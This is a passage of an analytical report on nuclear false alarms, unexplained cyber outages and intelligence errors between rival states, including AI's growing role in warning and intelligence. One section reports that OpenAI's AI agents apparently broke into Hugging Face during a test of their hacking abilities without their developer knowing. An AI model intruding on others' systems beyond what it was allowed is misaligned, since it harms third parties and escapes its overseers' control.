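The alert still lasted 33 minutes. Hart and Goldwater explain that the Pentagon's duty officer called the more serious conference at 2:49 to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. The 2023 reconstruction finds this explanation far too generous, since nobody has explained why he could not have ended the incident earlier, without a conference that set further precautions in motion. It argues that operators followed their checklists because the checklists didn't give them the option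 to distrust the equipment. The Pacific Command's aircraft took off 11 minutes after NORAD assessed the information as false. In Hart and Goldwater's account, it left even later, after NORAD's formal report.

NORAD then returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to look for the fault, and the false data reappeared on the afternoon of 6 June. The Strategic Air Command's screen showed about 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. Bomber crews were again starting their engines within two minutes. NORAD formally ruled out an attack after three and a half minutes, but the Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end its alert. This response is harder to defend than the response to the first alarm, because the command posts already knew that the system was producing false warnings.

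Finding the cause took far longer than either alarm lasted. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter on 7 June that engineers had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again. Several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause. A contractor eventually concluded that the chip was responsible, but a chip that inserts twos does not explain a screen showing six missiles or 9,000. The GAO put more of the blame on the message system, which did too little to check outgoing warnings. The engineers had weeks, the original equipment and no enemy to worry about, but they still could not explain everything. A government deciding during a crisis whether a similar failure was sabotage would have much less time and evidence.

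Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack if it had followed false data "introduced into the system". The question was sensible, but officers who train for that possibility have another reason to suspect sabotage and treat a meaningless number on a screen as the beginning of an attack.

The best-known story from this period may combine two alarms. In a memoir, Robert Gates, later defence secretary, recalled Brzezinski's account of being woken at three in the morning. Odom told him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then, in a second call, 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to 9 November 1979, and Gates blamed exercise tapes. Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour and the jump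 from a few hundred missiles to more than 2,000 both fit June, whereas the screens in November showed 1,400.

### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

Early on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The software had mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket engines. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The episode was over in minutes, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), and there is no sign that Soviet forces moved.

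In the popular version of the story, Petrov saved the world by not passing the warning on. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) tells it this way and adds that Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for breaking protocol. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from Russia's PIR Center, notes that the story has circulated in the Western media since 1993 and asks whether it is fact or fiction.

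Petrov was right to judge the warning false, but people disagree about what would have happened if he had not. The computer automatically sent the warning to the command posts above his, so he could not have kept it to himself. He telephoned his superiors and insisted that it was wrong. At least three more levels of command stood between him and a decision, and somebody there might have caught the error.

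The Soviet Union also probably would not have launched on a warning alone. Its forces were organised to absorb an attack and then retaliate. A warning could lead the General Staff to issue a preliminary command, which made the forces ready to fire, but a launch required nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Bruce Blair, whose timeline of an American launch decision appears earlier, disagreed. He believed that leaders who heard that an attack had begun and had only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated.

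The sceptics have the better evidence about Soviet plans. Blair questions whether frightened leaders would have kept to those plans, and no document can settle that. Either way, Petrov made the error much easier to catch. The designers were proud that their computers assessed attacks without human help, so it took some courage for a lieutenant colonel to contradict the computers.

### How close these alarms came to war

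Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980. They thought the system as a whole had worked, because people had recognised the data as false and prevented any irrevocable step. They saw sending crews to their bombers as a prudent precaution, with many more decisions by senior leaders required before an attack. Brown similarly assured Carter that human safeguards would prevent any irreversible action.

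In 1981 the GAO wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and in testimony four years later it said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Shulman wrote after the November alarm that such alerts were not rare and that he was disturbed by how complacently officials handled them.

These judgements conflict less than they appear to, because the senators were considering how close the country came to launching missiles, while the GAO was considering how its forces reacted. The senators have a good case that a launch was not close, since no alarm reached the conference that would have included the president and the sensors contradicted the false data from the start. But the forces' reaction matters more for escalation between two states, because a rival can mistake even a reversible step, such as starting a bomber's engines,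 for preparation to strike. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether a future false alarm could set off a chain reaction if Soviet officers saw the American alert on their own warning systems. An official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's.

The safeguards were also tested under favourable conditions. Scott Sagan, who treats these alarms as normal accidents in Perrow's sense, argues that officers might have been much more nervous if one of them had coincided with a Soviet missile test or if there had been serious political tension. The display on 3 June was also implausible in ways that helped the crews, since it showed missiles that would already have landed, yet nobody had noticed any impacts. If the error had produced plausible numbers, and the same numbers everywhere, the crews would have lost two of their three reasons for disbelieving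 it.

In these cases, independent sensors reliably exposed false data within minutes, which was not just luck. But the same cases also show that people did not always stop reacting once they knew the data was false, and that in 1983 a good deal depended on which officer was on duty.

### Gaps in the record

Governments have been slow to reveal these alarms. The public learned of the 3 and 6 June 1980 alarms soon afterwards, but the National Security Archive found that the 28 May alarm had been unknown until the Archive published Brown's memo in 2012. In 1979, sources told the *New York Times* that the November warning had not been urgent enough to notify top officials. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that American warning systems had continued to fail after 1980 without setting off alerts, but there is no public count of those failures like the one the senators produced.

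Much less information is available about Soviet false alarms. Semi-official histories briefly mention a few incidents, including one in the 1970s that resembled the American test-data alarm. One history dates the satellite alarm to July 1983 instead of September, which may be a mistake. Comparable records for China, India or Pakistan are even harder to find. The United States looks unusually prone to false alarms partly because it has published more about them.

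The record of false alarms also has a survivorship bias, because researchers can study a false alarm only if it did not lead to a nuclear war. In every known case, something stopped the escalation. This would be true if the safeguards worked 99 times in 100, or if they worked only half the time and the world had been lucky so far. The details of the alarms are more informative than their outcome because they show which checks worked, how quickly, and which ones people ignored.

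### What is being automated now

Computers have long been part of missile warning, and the Soviet alarm of 1983 came from an algorithm. The current debate is about machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, finds no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or its formal procedures for deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. He expects this to change over the next decade.

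*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes a 2025 statement by General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who said that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions. Cotton also saw opportunities to adopt it in the "nuclear systems architecture", always under human authority. His statement describes a plan and does not show that any warning system uses machine learning today.

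Saltini and colleagues go further and think it highly likely that integration has already begun. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with America's nuclear-weapons agency and its laboratories. In those projects, researchers with security clearances test language models on scientific problems or evaluate what the models can do in the nuclear domain, neither of which involves connecting a model to a radar. Saltini and colleagues also expect AI to combine data from several sensors, which could reduce false alarms and confirm real threats faster, but they present this as an assumption based on official documents.

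Armed forces already use AI in systems that surround nuclear command. Messmer notes that it supports decisions in military applications such as identifying targets. Shanahan, a lieutenant general, points to the image-recognition software of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, and to the generative AI tools that American agencies are testing. An error in one of these could reach a president in an ordinary intelligence assessment, and the people in the room might not know that AI had contributed to it. This is closer to false intelligence than to false warning, and it could happen without anyone deciding to put AI into nuclear command.

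Governments have mostly promised to keep people in charge of launching weapons. The American defence act for 2025 includes a policy statement that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, among them the rule that people must act to carry out a president's order. But people were in charge during all the false alarms described above. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) argues that human control of the launch decision offers limited protection if the information behind it is false. In the paper's account, automatic checks might correct invented threat data, or operators might catch the error by comparing the data with the original sensor readings. If both fail, the false data become the basis for recommending a strike.

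### Whether machine learning would have prevented these errors

Machine learning would probably have helped most with the alarms that real objects caused. A radar that has tracked thousands of falling rocket parts provides many training examples, and the thousands of routine conferences around 1980 show how much harmless data the sensors collected. A well-trained program might have recognised the object over Oregon in October 1979. It could also have learned to recognise sunlight on high cloud in satellite data, if its training data included the right conditions. Engineers could do some of this with ordinary rules, though, once they knew what to look for.

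The test data of November 1979 would have been much harder for a machine-learning program to recognise as a false alarm. The data simulated a Soviet attack, and a program trained on simulated attacks might have identified them as an attack with great confidence. Only a comparison with the live sensors could show that the attack was not real, and NORAD's staff made that comparison by contacting the radar sites.

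In June 1980, NORAD's computers correctly found no missiles, but a faulty chip then corrupted the outgoing message, so a better program for analysing sensor data would not have prevented the false alarm. NORAD adopted simple remedies. It added software to check outgoing messages against their input, gave staff a display of what they were sending, and stopped using the attack-warning format for messages that tested the lines. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

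AI could have made that alarm more convincing. The 2023 reconstruction includes a hypothetical in which the officers see a sophisticated algorithmic assessment instead of a row of odd numbers. A call to NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the program had reached its conclusion. Combining data from many sources could also hide the disagreements between screens that made the crews suspicious. Displaying the raw readings beside the system's assessment would reduce this danger.

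Petrov's main argument was that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, a judgement about strategy rather than about what the satellite had detected. An engineer could write this into a program as a rule, but an enemy who learned of the rule could exploit it by attacking with a few missiles first. Messmer doubts that a program could learn such judgement from data, because nuclear crises are rare and each depends heavily on the history of the states involved.

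She does see a possible benefit in faster analysis, which could give leaders more time to think. That would help when the evidence is ambiguous and people are waiting for a second sensor. But it would have saved little time on 3 June 1980, because NORAD correctly judged the alarm false about three minutes after the first false missiles appeared. The command posts took another half an hour to stand down.

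## Computer outages and intrusions whose cause was unclear

The officers who received false missile warnings in 1979 and 1980 could check whether radar had detected anything. Officers whose network has failed have no equivalent check, and a careful intruder would try to make the damage look like a bad update. Even if the officers find an intruder, they have to work out who it is and what it wanted.

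### Why these events are hard to interpret

*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020), an essay by a nuclear-policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, distinguishes two kinds of cyber operation. Espionage copies data from a computer system without otherwise damaging it. An attack undermines the system, usually by corrupting its data or making them unavailable. Both can begin with the same break-in, so defenders who find malware (hostile software) have to analyze it to learn what it can do, and a crisis may develop before they finish. Even if they quickly and confidently determine that the malware only copies data, the intruder can still use the security hole to bring in something destructive until they find and close it.

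States also plant malware in peacetime and leave it dormant for a possible war. A government that discovers this malware before it has done any harm still has to decide who planted it. Bombs seldom raise this problem, because states generally use them soon after deciding to strike.

Malware can also damage systems the attacker never meant to touch. It spreads through connections between networks, some of which the attacker may not know about, whereas a bomb's effects are limited by geography and planners can often estimate the chance that it will miss. The attacker usually cannot test malware properly either, because it has to fit one particular target and stops working once the target's owner discovers it and repairs the weakness.

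A skillful cyberattack is also hard to tell from a breakdown. The owner of a bombed radar station knows it was attacked, but data lost to a cyberattack may seem to have been lost through a malfunction. Stuxnet, a virus that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant while showing the operators reassuring readings. After Stuxnet, engineers cannot assume that a fault is accidental because it looks accidental. Acton argues that a state that doubts its ability to detect an attack could rationally conclude that one is under way even without any sign of it.

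To attribute an incident, investigators must establish whether there was an intruder, who it was, and whether a government gave the order. They generally become more accurate and more confident the longer they work. In a crisis, leaders may have to respond before investigators have established whether there was an intruder.

### Three ways to see an attack on the deterrent

Acton describes three ways in which a state in a crisis or conventional war could wrongly conclude that its opponent was using cyberattacks to undermine its nuclear deterrent.

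A state could mistake espionage for an attack. Nuclear rivals have good defensive reasons to watch each other's forces, such as spotting preparations for a launch. Hacking may let them watch continuously, which no practical fleet of high-resolution satellites could do. But a government that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network cannot quickly rule out sabotage. Even if it decides the intruder was only spying, it may fear that the spy was locating its mobile missiles to help destroy them. It also knows that some of its defences have failed, whereas it would seldom learn whether its camouflage had fooled a satellite.

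An attack on an ordinary military network could spread to a nuclear one. If one of the navies in the disputed strait disabled the other's supply computers, the malware might reach a communications link that also serves nuclear forces. The victim would then see an attack on its deterrent, although the attacker only wanted to delay fuel deliveries. Physically separating the networks helps but does not fully protect them. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft, missiles or other delivery systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and these could link the two sets of networks.

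A state could also blame its opponent for a third party's intrusion. Acton noted that China, Russia and North Korea all had reasons to penetrate American nuclear systems. If Washington found malware there during a confrontation with one of them, it might feel compelled to assume that country was responsible. Strategists call a war between two states "catalytic" if a third party sets it off. During the Cold War, some Americans worried that China might fire missiles at one or both superpowers to start such a war. Acton called that fear absurd, but he thought cyber operations made an unintended catalytic war plausible, because the third party may only have been spying.

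All three cases involve a real hack. Acton also discusses, more briefly, a scenario without one, in which a component fails because of age or bad design and the operators attribute the failure to a cyberattack. He suspects that they would find this explanation especially tempting if their superiors would otherwise blame them for the breakdown.

The danger would depend on which state mistook the failure for an attack. China and Russia already fear that the United States wants to be able to destroy their nuclear forces, so they might feel pressure to use their weapons before losing them. The United States has been more confident that its forces would survive, but it might conclude that Russia was disabling its warning system, which also guides its missile defences, to prepare for a nuclear strike. American policy in 2018 explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to a non-nuclear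 attack on those systems. A government might also respond by making nuclear threats or dispersing its mobile missiles.

Fear of hacking can make a nuclear force more dangerous even before a crisis. A government that expects to lose its communications might authorise commanders in advance to launch on their own judgement, and one of them could then mistake a local breakdown for an attack. Acton cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner who interviewed officers during the Cold War and found them inclined to treat a communications blackout as an attack. Blackouts are now much less likely, and the United States no longer delegates launch authority in this way.

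Acton's argument is mostly about incentives, and he offers few cases. Experts also disagree about how vulnerable the networks are. Three Russian specialists, including a former general in the missile forces, thought their country's nuclear command systems were probably too isolated to hack, but considered the radio links to satellites more vulnerable. Another Russian scholar called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats. Acton's argument can hold despite this disagreement because it depends on what governments fear, and a government can be wrong about why its network stopped working even if the network is perfectly secure.

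### Intruders nobody expected

Acton cites a case from February 1998 in which the United States suspected the wrong culprit. It was preparing to bomb Iraq when it discovered that somebody had broken into its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, said the government "assumed" that Baghdad was responsible. Investigators traced the intrusions, known as Solar Sunrise, to teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

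Officials had reason to suspect Iraq, which was about to be bombed and had an obvious interest in disrupting the forces involved. But motive and timing did not show who was in the network. Jervis's "evoked set" fits the case well, because the people trying to explain the intrusion were already thinking about Iraq. The case shows how readily officials can settle on a suspect. It is much weaker evidence of what they would do next, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to use in response to a mistaken reprisal.

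In July 2026, OpenAI did not at first know that it was responsible for an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI's technical report of August dates the attack to 11–13 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had probably done it during a test of their hacking abilities.

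The victim was a company, so the case is not evidence of how a state would respond. It does complicate the idea of an unordered action, because a government might not know that its own software agents had broken into a rival's network, whereas it would know if its air-defence battery had fired without an order. It could deny responsibility in good faith, find out a week later that it was wrong, and then have much more trouble persuading anyone that the intrusion was an accident.

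### Three outages before the cause was known

In January 2023, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped departures across the country after a failure in the system that alerts pilots and airports to hazards. In *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos*, Rose, Kim and Chappell (2026) write that the outage raised fears of a cyberattack. The FAA later determined that contract workers had accidentally deleted critical files.

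When Windows computers around the world crashed in July 2024, many people suspected an attack. The cause was a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, which is meant to protect computers from intruders.

The outages of November 2026 are more useful as evidence because officials gave repeated explanations as the investigation went on. They began on 12 November, when Microsoft's email and Teams services failed. IT-Online's *Microsoft outage exposes risks of concentrated digital workflows* (2026) counts 74 affected countries. Microsoft had not confirmed a cause, and users of X speculated about a cyberattack amid reports of trouble at Google and Amazon. Microsoft denied that it was a cyberattack while still struggling to restore service, according to Outlook India's *Microsoft Outlook Outage Explained* (2026).

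IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) summarises Microsoft's preliminary findings. A software defect had entered its gateway servers undetected in July. In November, a routine transfer of Teams traffic increased the load on those servers when about 14 per cent of their capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason. As servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to the others, which then failed too, until more than 80 per cent were unresponsive. This sequence closely matches what Perrow meant by a normal accident.

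At about 3:30 the next afternoon, Washington time, the network that carries radar data and radio communications for air traffic control became unstable. According to the agency's account in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), about 1,000 connection attempts were hitting the network every four or five seconds, disrupting 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The FAA stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 that evening, the longest such halt since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air all landed safely.

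A denial-of-service attack also uses a flood of connection attempts to overwhelm a network. The incident came a day after the Microsoft failure, so people had good reason to ask whether the two were connected.

### What officials said, and when

On the evening of 13 November, Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, blamed overloaded old equipment. Rose and colleagues report that he had no ready answer when journalists asked why it would overload on an ordinary day. Beside him, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said there was "zero evidence" of a cyberattack. Cybernews' *US transport chief reveals reason for national ground stop* (2026) quotes him denying an attack outright, then adding that officials were "still working through that process".

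The next day Duffy blamed a faulty router, a device that directs traffic between networks, as Boggs (2026) reports in *What caused the FAA ground stop?*. FAA head Bryan Bedford said there was no evidence of anything "nefarious" or related to AI, though investigators were still trying to identify the defective equipment. On 15 November, the FAA traced the excess traffic to a radar site in Texas and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where its contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The FAA again found no indication of an attack, this time "based on all available evidence".

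More systems then failed. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) lists a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a fault at United Airlines on 16 November, followed the next day by problems at Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence. The NSA said that scheduled maintenance had temporarily degraded some of its internal systems, which included a classified communications network.

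On 18 November, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a congressional committee that the outages were separate and not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. He qualified this as "based on what we know today", according to The Straits Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026). He also said threats from Iran had increased substantially, but did not connect Iran with the outages.

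L3Harris gave a fuller explanation on 30 November, saying that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent change from copper wire to optical fibre had made the problem worse (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The FAA's preliminary analysis, which Bedford presented to Congress the next day, put more weight on human error. According to his testimony, quoted in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, a technician had tried to install the router in October and given up. When the technician returned on 13 November, he did not know that the main fibre line had a fault, which prevented the router from configuring itself properly. He eventually forced the installation through, which set off a flood of signals over a backup copper line.

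That is the latest official finding, and the FAA was still evaluating it. The companies dispute who was at fault. *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, describes an analysis in which Cisco, the maker of the older routers, found that L3Harris had put the new ones in unsuitable parts of the network with a broadcasting feature switched on. The maker of the new routers said they had worked as L3Harris configured them. On 2 December, Duffy accused L3Harris of withholding its logs and asked the department's inspector general to investigate. L3Harris denied withholding the logs.

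### How much the denials were worth

Officials ruled out an attack within hours, but even a preliminary account of the cause took 18 days. As far as anyone knows, the early denials were right. At the time, though, "zero evidence" was weak reassurance, because officials could not yet explain the failure and a skilled attacker would try to leave no evidence. The government also had an interest in calming the public. Duffy later used the incident to argue for more money to replace the old network, which is easier to justify after an equipment failure.

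The denials did not persuade everyone. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), relaying *Guardian* reporting, describes people in the United States and Britain panic-buying generators and emergency supplies. A rival government would have had at least as much reason to doubt what American officials said about American networks.

The best early evidence against an attack was that the flood was coming partly from a site where a technician had been installing a router that day. Many of the other failures also began when someone changed something. Apple blamed an internal update and the NSA blamed maintenance. At Workday, which makes personnel software, the failure began during a test of its recovery site, according to Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*. Officers with blank warning screens could therefore learn a lot by asking who had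 worked on the network that day. The answer would not be conclusive, because an intruder could tamper with an update or strike during scheduled maintenance, but asking is quick and does not require identifying a hacker.

The engineers stopped the flood without knowing its cause. An FAA employee helped trace it to El Dorado within hours, and the network stabilised once L3Harris blocked the two sites. This is encouraging for military networks, since restoring a warning system quickly would relieve much of the pressure to act, even if nobody could yet explain the failure. However, Cisco concluded that L3Harris had been slow to detect the instability, which prolonged the disruption. After a router upgrade caused a similar failure in 2009, the FAA found that the system meant to warn engineers about overloaded routers had also failed.

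This case does not support Acton's suspicion that operators would blame a hacker to protect themselves, since the companies blamed one another. They may have done so because the government had identified the contractor's work as the cause so early, which made it hard to blame a foreign culprit.

The run of failures is harder to dismiss as coincidence, but Clayton offered a partial explanation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Outages Test System Resilience as Officials Reject Coordinated Attack* (2026) reports his view that organisations had been taking systems offline to repair security weaknesses, and that some had not restarted properly. Specialists told the *Guardian* that AI models were finding software flaws faster than companies could safely fix them. If they are right, fear of attack can produce a cluster of outages that looks like an attack. A state that expected its rival to strike might rush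 repairs to many networks in the same week and break several of them.

This explanation does not fit the two largest failures. The ground stop began with the replacement of old wiring, and Microsoft's defect had been in place since July. Attention to the failures probably also made the cluster look bigger. The fault at United delayed about 150 flights, and the one at Marriott affected people trying to sign in to its website and app. In another week, few people would have listed either alongside a nationwide ground stop.

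### What an aviation outage cannot reveal

The FAA could safely keep aircraft on the ground whether a hacker or a technician was responsible, and doing so threatened nobody. A government that loses its missile warning has no response that is safe whatever the cause. If it does nothing, it remains without warning of an attack, and if it puts its forces on alert, it may frighten its rival.

Most of the systems in these cases were civilian, and none of the outages happened during a military stand-off between nuclear powers. The NSA's network was the closest to a strategic system, but the agency said its most important capabilities kept working. No government retaliated in any of the cases, including Solar Sunrise, so they provide no evidence about how a mistaken belief might lead to a clash.

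The list also leaves out any attack that investigators wrongly recorded as a fault. Outages with a confirmed innocent cause can show that suspicion is often mistaken, but not what share of all suspicions are mistaken.

### Whether cyberattacks lead to military retaliation

The record of real cyberattacks suggests that a government that wrongly believes it has suffered one would usually not respond with force. Healey and Jervis, who normally side with the pessimists, review this record in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020). At that time, no state was publicly known to have responded to another state's cyberattack with conventional military force. The best-known armed response was an Israeli strike on a building used by hackers from Hamas, which is not a state, and Israel gave enough warning for the building to be empty.

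States had damaged an enrichment plant, attacked banks and a film studio, disrupted British hospitals, cut off electricity in Ukraine in winter and interfered in an American election. Even the worst of these provocations brought mild responses, or covert ones that nobody has yet revealed. In what Healey and Jervis consider perhaps the most comprehensive statistical study, Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness found that rivals tended to respond only to lower-level incidents, usually tit for tat, and more to check the intrusion than to gain the upper hand.

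Researchers have offered several reasons for this restraint. Joshua Rovner argues that states treat hacking mainly as a contest between intelligence services, which has different rules from a military one. Others think rivals have tacitly agreed on how far they can go. Cyber operations can also let leaders respond without killing anyone. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes that might have killed about 150 people but allowed a cyber operation against Iranian computers. Iran did not respond with violence.

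This is strong evidence against the idea that any cyber incident between rivals is likely to start a war. If governments hold back after real attacks, they should usually hold back after an unexplained outage, when they are less sure that anybody attacked them.

Healey and Jervis reply that the restraint may depend on the circumstances. They argue that cyber operations relieve pressure during general peace, or when all sides strongly want to limit the conflict. Most of the evidence comes from such periods. In an acute crisis, they expect the same capabilities to create more opportunities for provocation, misperception and mistakes, and each side's reaction could then intensify the other's. During a naval standoff, for example, an intrusion that would normally look like routine spying could look like preparation for a strike.

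Healey and Jervis raise a similar doubt about the strategy that US Cyber Command adopted in 2018, which calls for constantly confronting adversaries in cyberspace instead of waiting to deter an attack. Its supporters expect adversaries to back off and each side to learn what the other will tolerate. Healey and Jervis think adversaries might instead see a challenge they have to meet. If Acton is right, more operations inside other states' networks would also create more chances for someone to mistake spying for sabotage or let malware spread too far.

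The reply is plausible, but it rests more on reasoning than on cases, because few cyber incidents have coincided with an acute crisis. Solar Sunrise is one of the closest examples. The United States was about to go to war when it found the intruders, and its officials suspected the wrong party, but they learned of their mistake before anyone acted on it. Optimists can count the case as another example of restraint, although the suspect was a much weaker state that could not threaten American nuclear forces.

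## Weapons and intelligence errors between rival states

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered that an intelligence report prepared with the help of AI had wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The mistake was more dangerous than their predecessors' suspicion of Iraq in 1998. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

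### The report on the Chinese ship

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* traces the error to an analyst at Special Operations Command. The analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with open sources and classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. The military prepared to intercept the ship, and armed personnel got ready to board. Officials looked more closely at the report only shortly before the operation, discovered the chatbot's error and called off the boarding.

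The second use of AI, to put the answer into the standard report format, may have mattered as much as the first. An officer might have doubted a chatbot's answer, but officers are used to relying on reports in that format. In June 1980, absurd numbers on the screens helped the crews see that something was wrong, but the formatting in 2026 made a wrong answer look like ordinary intelligence. Shanahan had warned of this danger and wanted nuclear states to examine their conventional sensors and platforms for it too.

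This was false intelligence, not a false warning of attack. No sensor had reported a missile, and the Americans were not responding to a supposed Chinese strike. A cargo ship takes days to cross a sea, so they had more time than a president has after a missile warning, and a shortage of minutes does not explain the mistake. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI was adding to the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts might trust it too readily. Experiments on automation bias test the claim about trust more directly. The report also matched its readers' existing worries, since the United States was at war with Iran partly over nuclear weapons.

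CNN's account rests on unnamed sources, not all of whom support every part of it. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* attributes the move to intercept the ship to four sources and the preparations for boarding to two, whereas Ynetnews attributes both to all four. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's prediction about what China would have done. The embassy bombing of 1999 and the aircraft collision of 2001 killed people without starting a war, but the United States intended neither, whereas it would have boarded this ship deliberately.

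The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. An official told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification" of its intelligence. That commitment is hard to reconcile with officials' statements to CNN that different parts of the military use different AI tools and that no single set of rules governs how to check the results.

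CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not report the ship's destination either. Without knowing the cargo, outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot invented the nuclear components or mistook similar items for them, as a human analyst might have. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through before it circulated, or whether the analyst knew about the error.

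It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, though this may make little difference. A former official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* called the internal tools "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The number of users is a bigger concern. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million defence personnel used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service within five months. One of CNN's sources also said the ship report was not an isolated case.

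A person was involved at every stage, and people eventually caught the error, which supports human review, but they caught it very late. If they had caught it a few hours later, Americans would have been searching a Chinese ship for weapons parts that were not there. The Chinese government could have asked the owners what was on board, and might well have concluded that the United States had invented the charge as a pretext. US officials would then have had to persuade China that a chatbot had caused the error.

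### The Indian missile that landed in Pakistan

India had to make a similar argument in March 2022. On 9 March, one of its BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles flew into Pakistan and came down near Mian Channu, in Punjab province. It damaged some property but killed nobody, and Pakistan's military said it was unarmed. This was an unordered action, in the terms used here, and it is the only case in this section in which a nuclear-armed state's weapon landed on the territory of a nuclear-armed rival.

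Pakistan's military announced the incident on the evening of 10 March. India acknowledged it the next day, two days after the launch. The Indian defence ministry said that a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance had caused the accidental firing, which it called deeply regrettable. In August, the Indian air force instead said its court of inquiry had found that three officers had departed from standard operating procedures. The government dismissed them.

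Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. It treated the launch as dangerous incompetence and did not publicly call it the start of an attack. Its foreign ministry asked why India had not told Pakistan immediately, and whether the Indian armed forces or "rogue elements" had been handling the missile. It also asked for a joint investigation, but India did not grant one, and Pakistan later rejected the findings of the Indian inquiry as inadequate.

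The circumstances made restraint easier. Only one missile had arrived, it had not exploded, and nothing followed it. Petrov had doubted that a real attack would begin with only five missiles, and a single unarmed one is even less like an opening strike. The two armies had also renewed a ceasefire along the Line of Control in Kashmir a year earlier. Restraint would have been harder if the missile had carried a warhead and hit a barracks during a border clash.

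India could have told Pakistan about the launch before it knew the cause. The two governments had crisis lines for this kind of message, and a statement within minutes that nobody had ordered the launch would have been useful. By the time India spoke, Pakistan had already decided how to respond. The delay also made it look as if India had been forced to explain.

India did further harm by first blaming its equipment and later its officers, which gave Pakistan a reason to distrust India's first statement after the next accident. India never withdrew its central claim that nobody meant to fire at Pakistan, since equipment failure and human error are both accidents. It may have sincerely believed in the malfunction in March, as inquiries often correct early accounts, but Pakistan could not tell whether it had.

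Pakistan could not check the August account either. It had the wreckage and its own radar tracks, which could show where the missile came from and how it flew, but the evidence about intention was in India, in the launcher, the maintenance records and the crew's memories. Letting Pakistani investigators examine that evidence would have exposed details of a weapon that India might one day use against Pakistan. A government with an honest explanation has much the same reason to refuse an inspection as one that is lying, so a refusal is only weak evidence that the explanation is false.

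An act is sometimes better evidence of intent than anything the government says about it. India had little to gain from dropping an unarmed missile on rural Punjab, and admitting to the accident was embarrassing. A suspicious officer could still have wondered whether India was testing Pakistan's air defences.

### An airliner and a ship's radar

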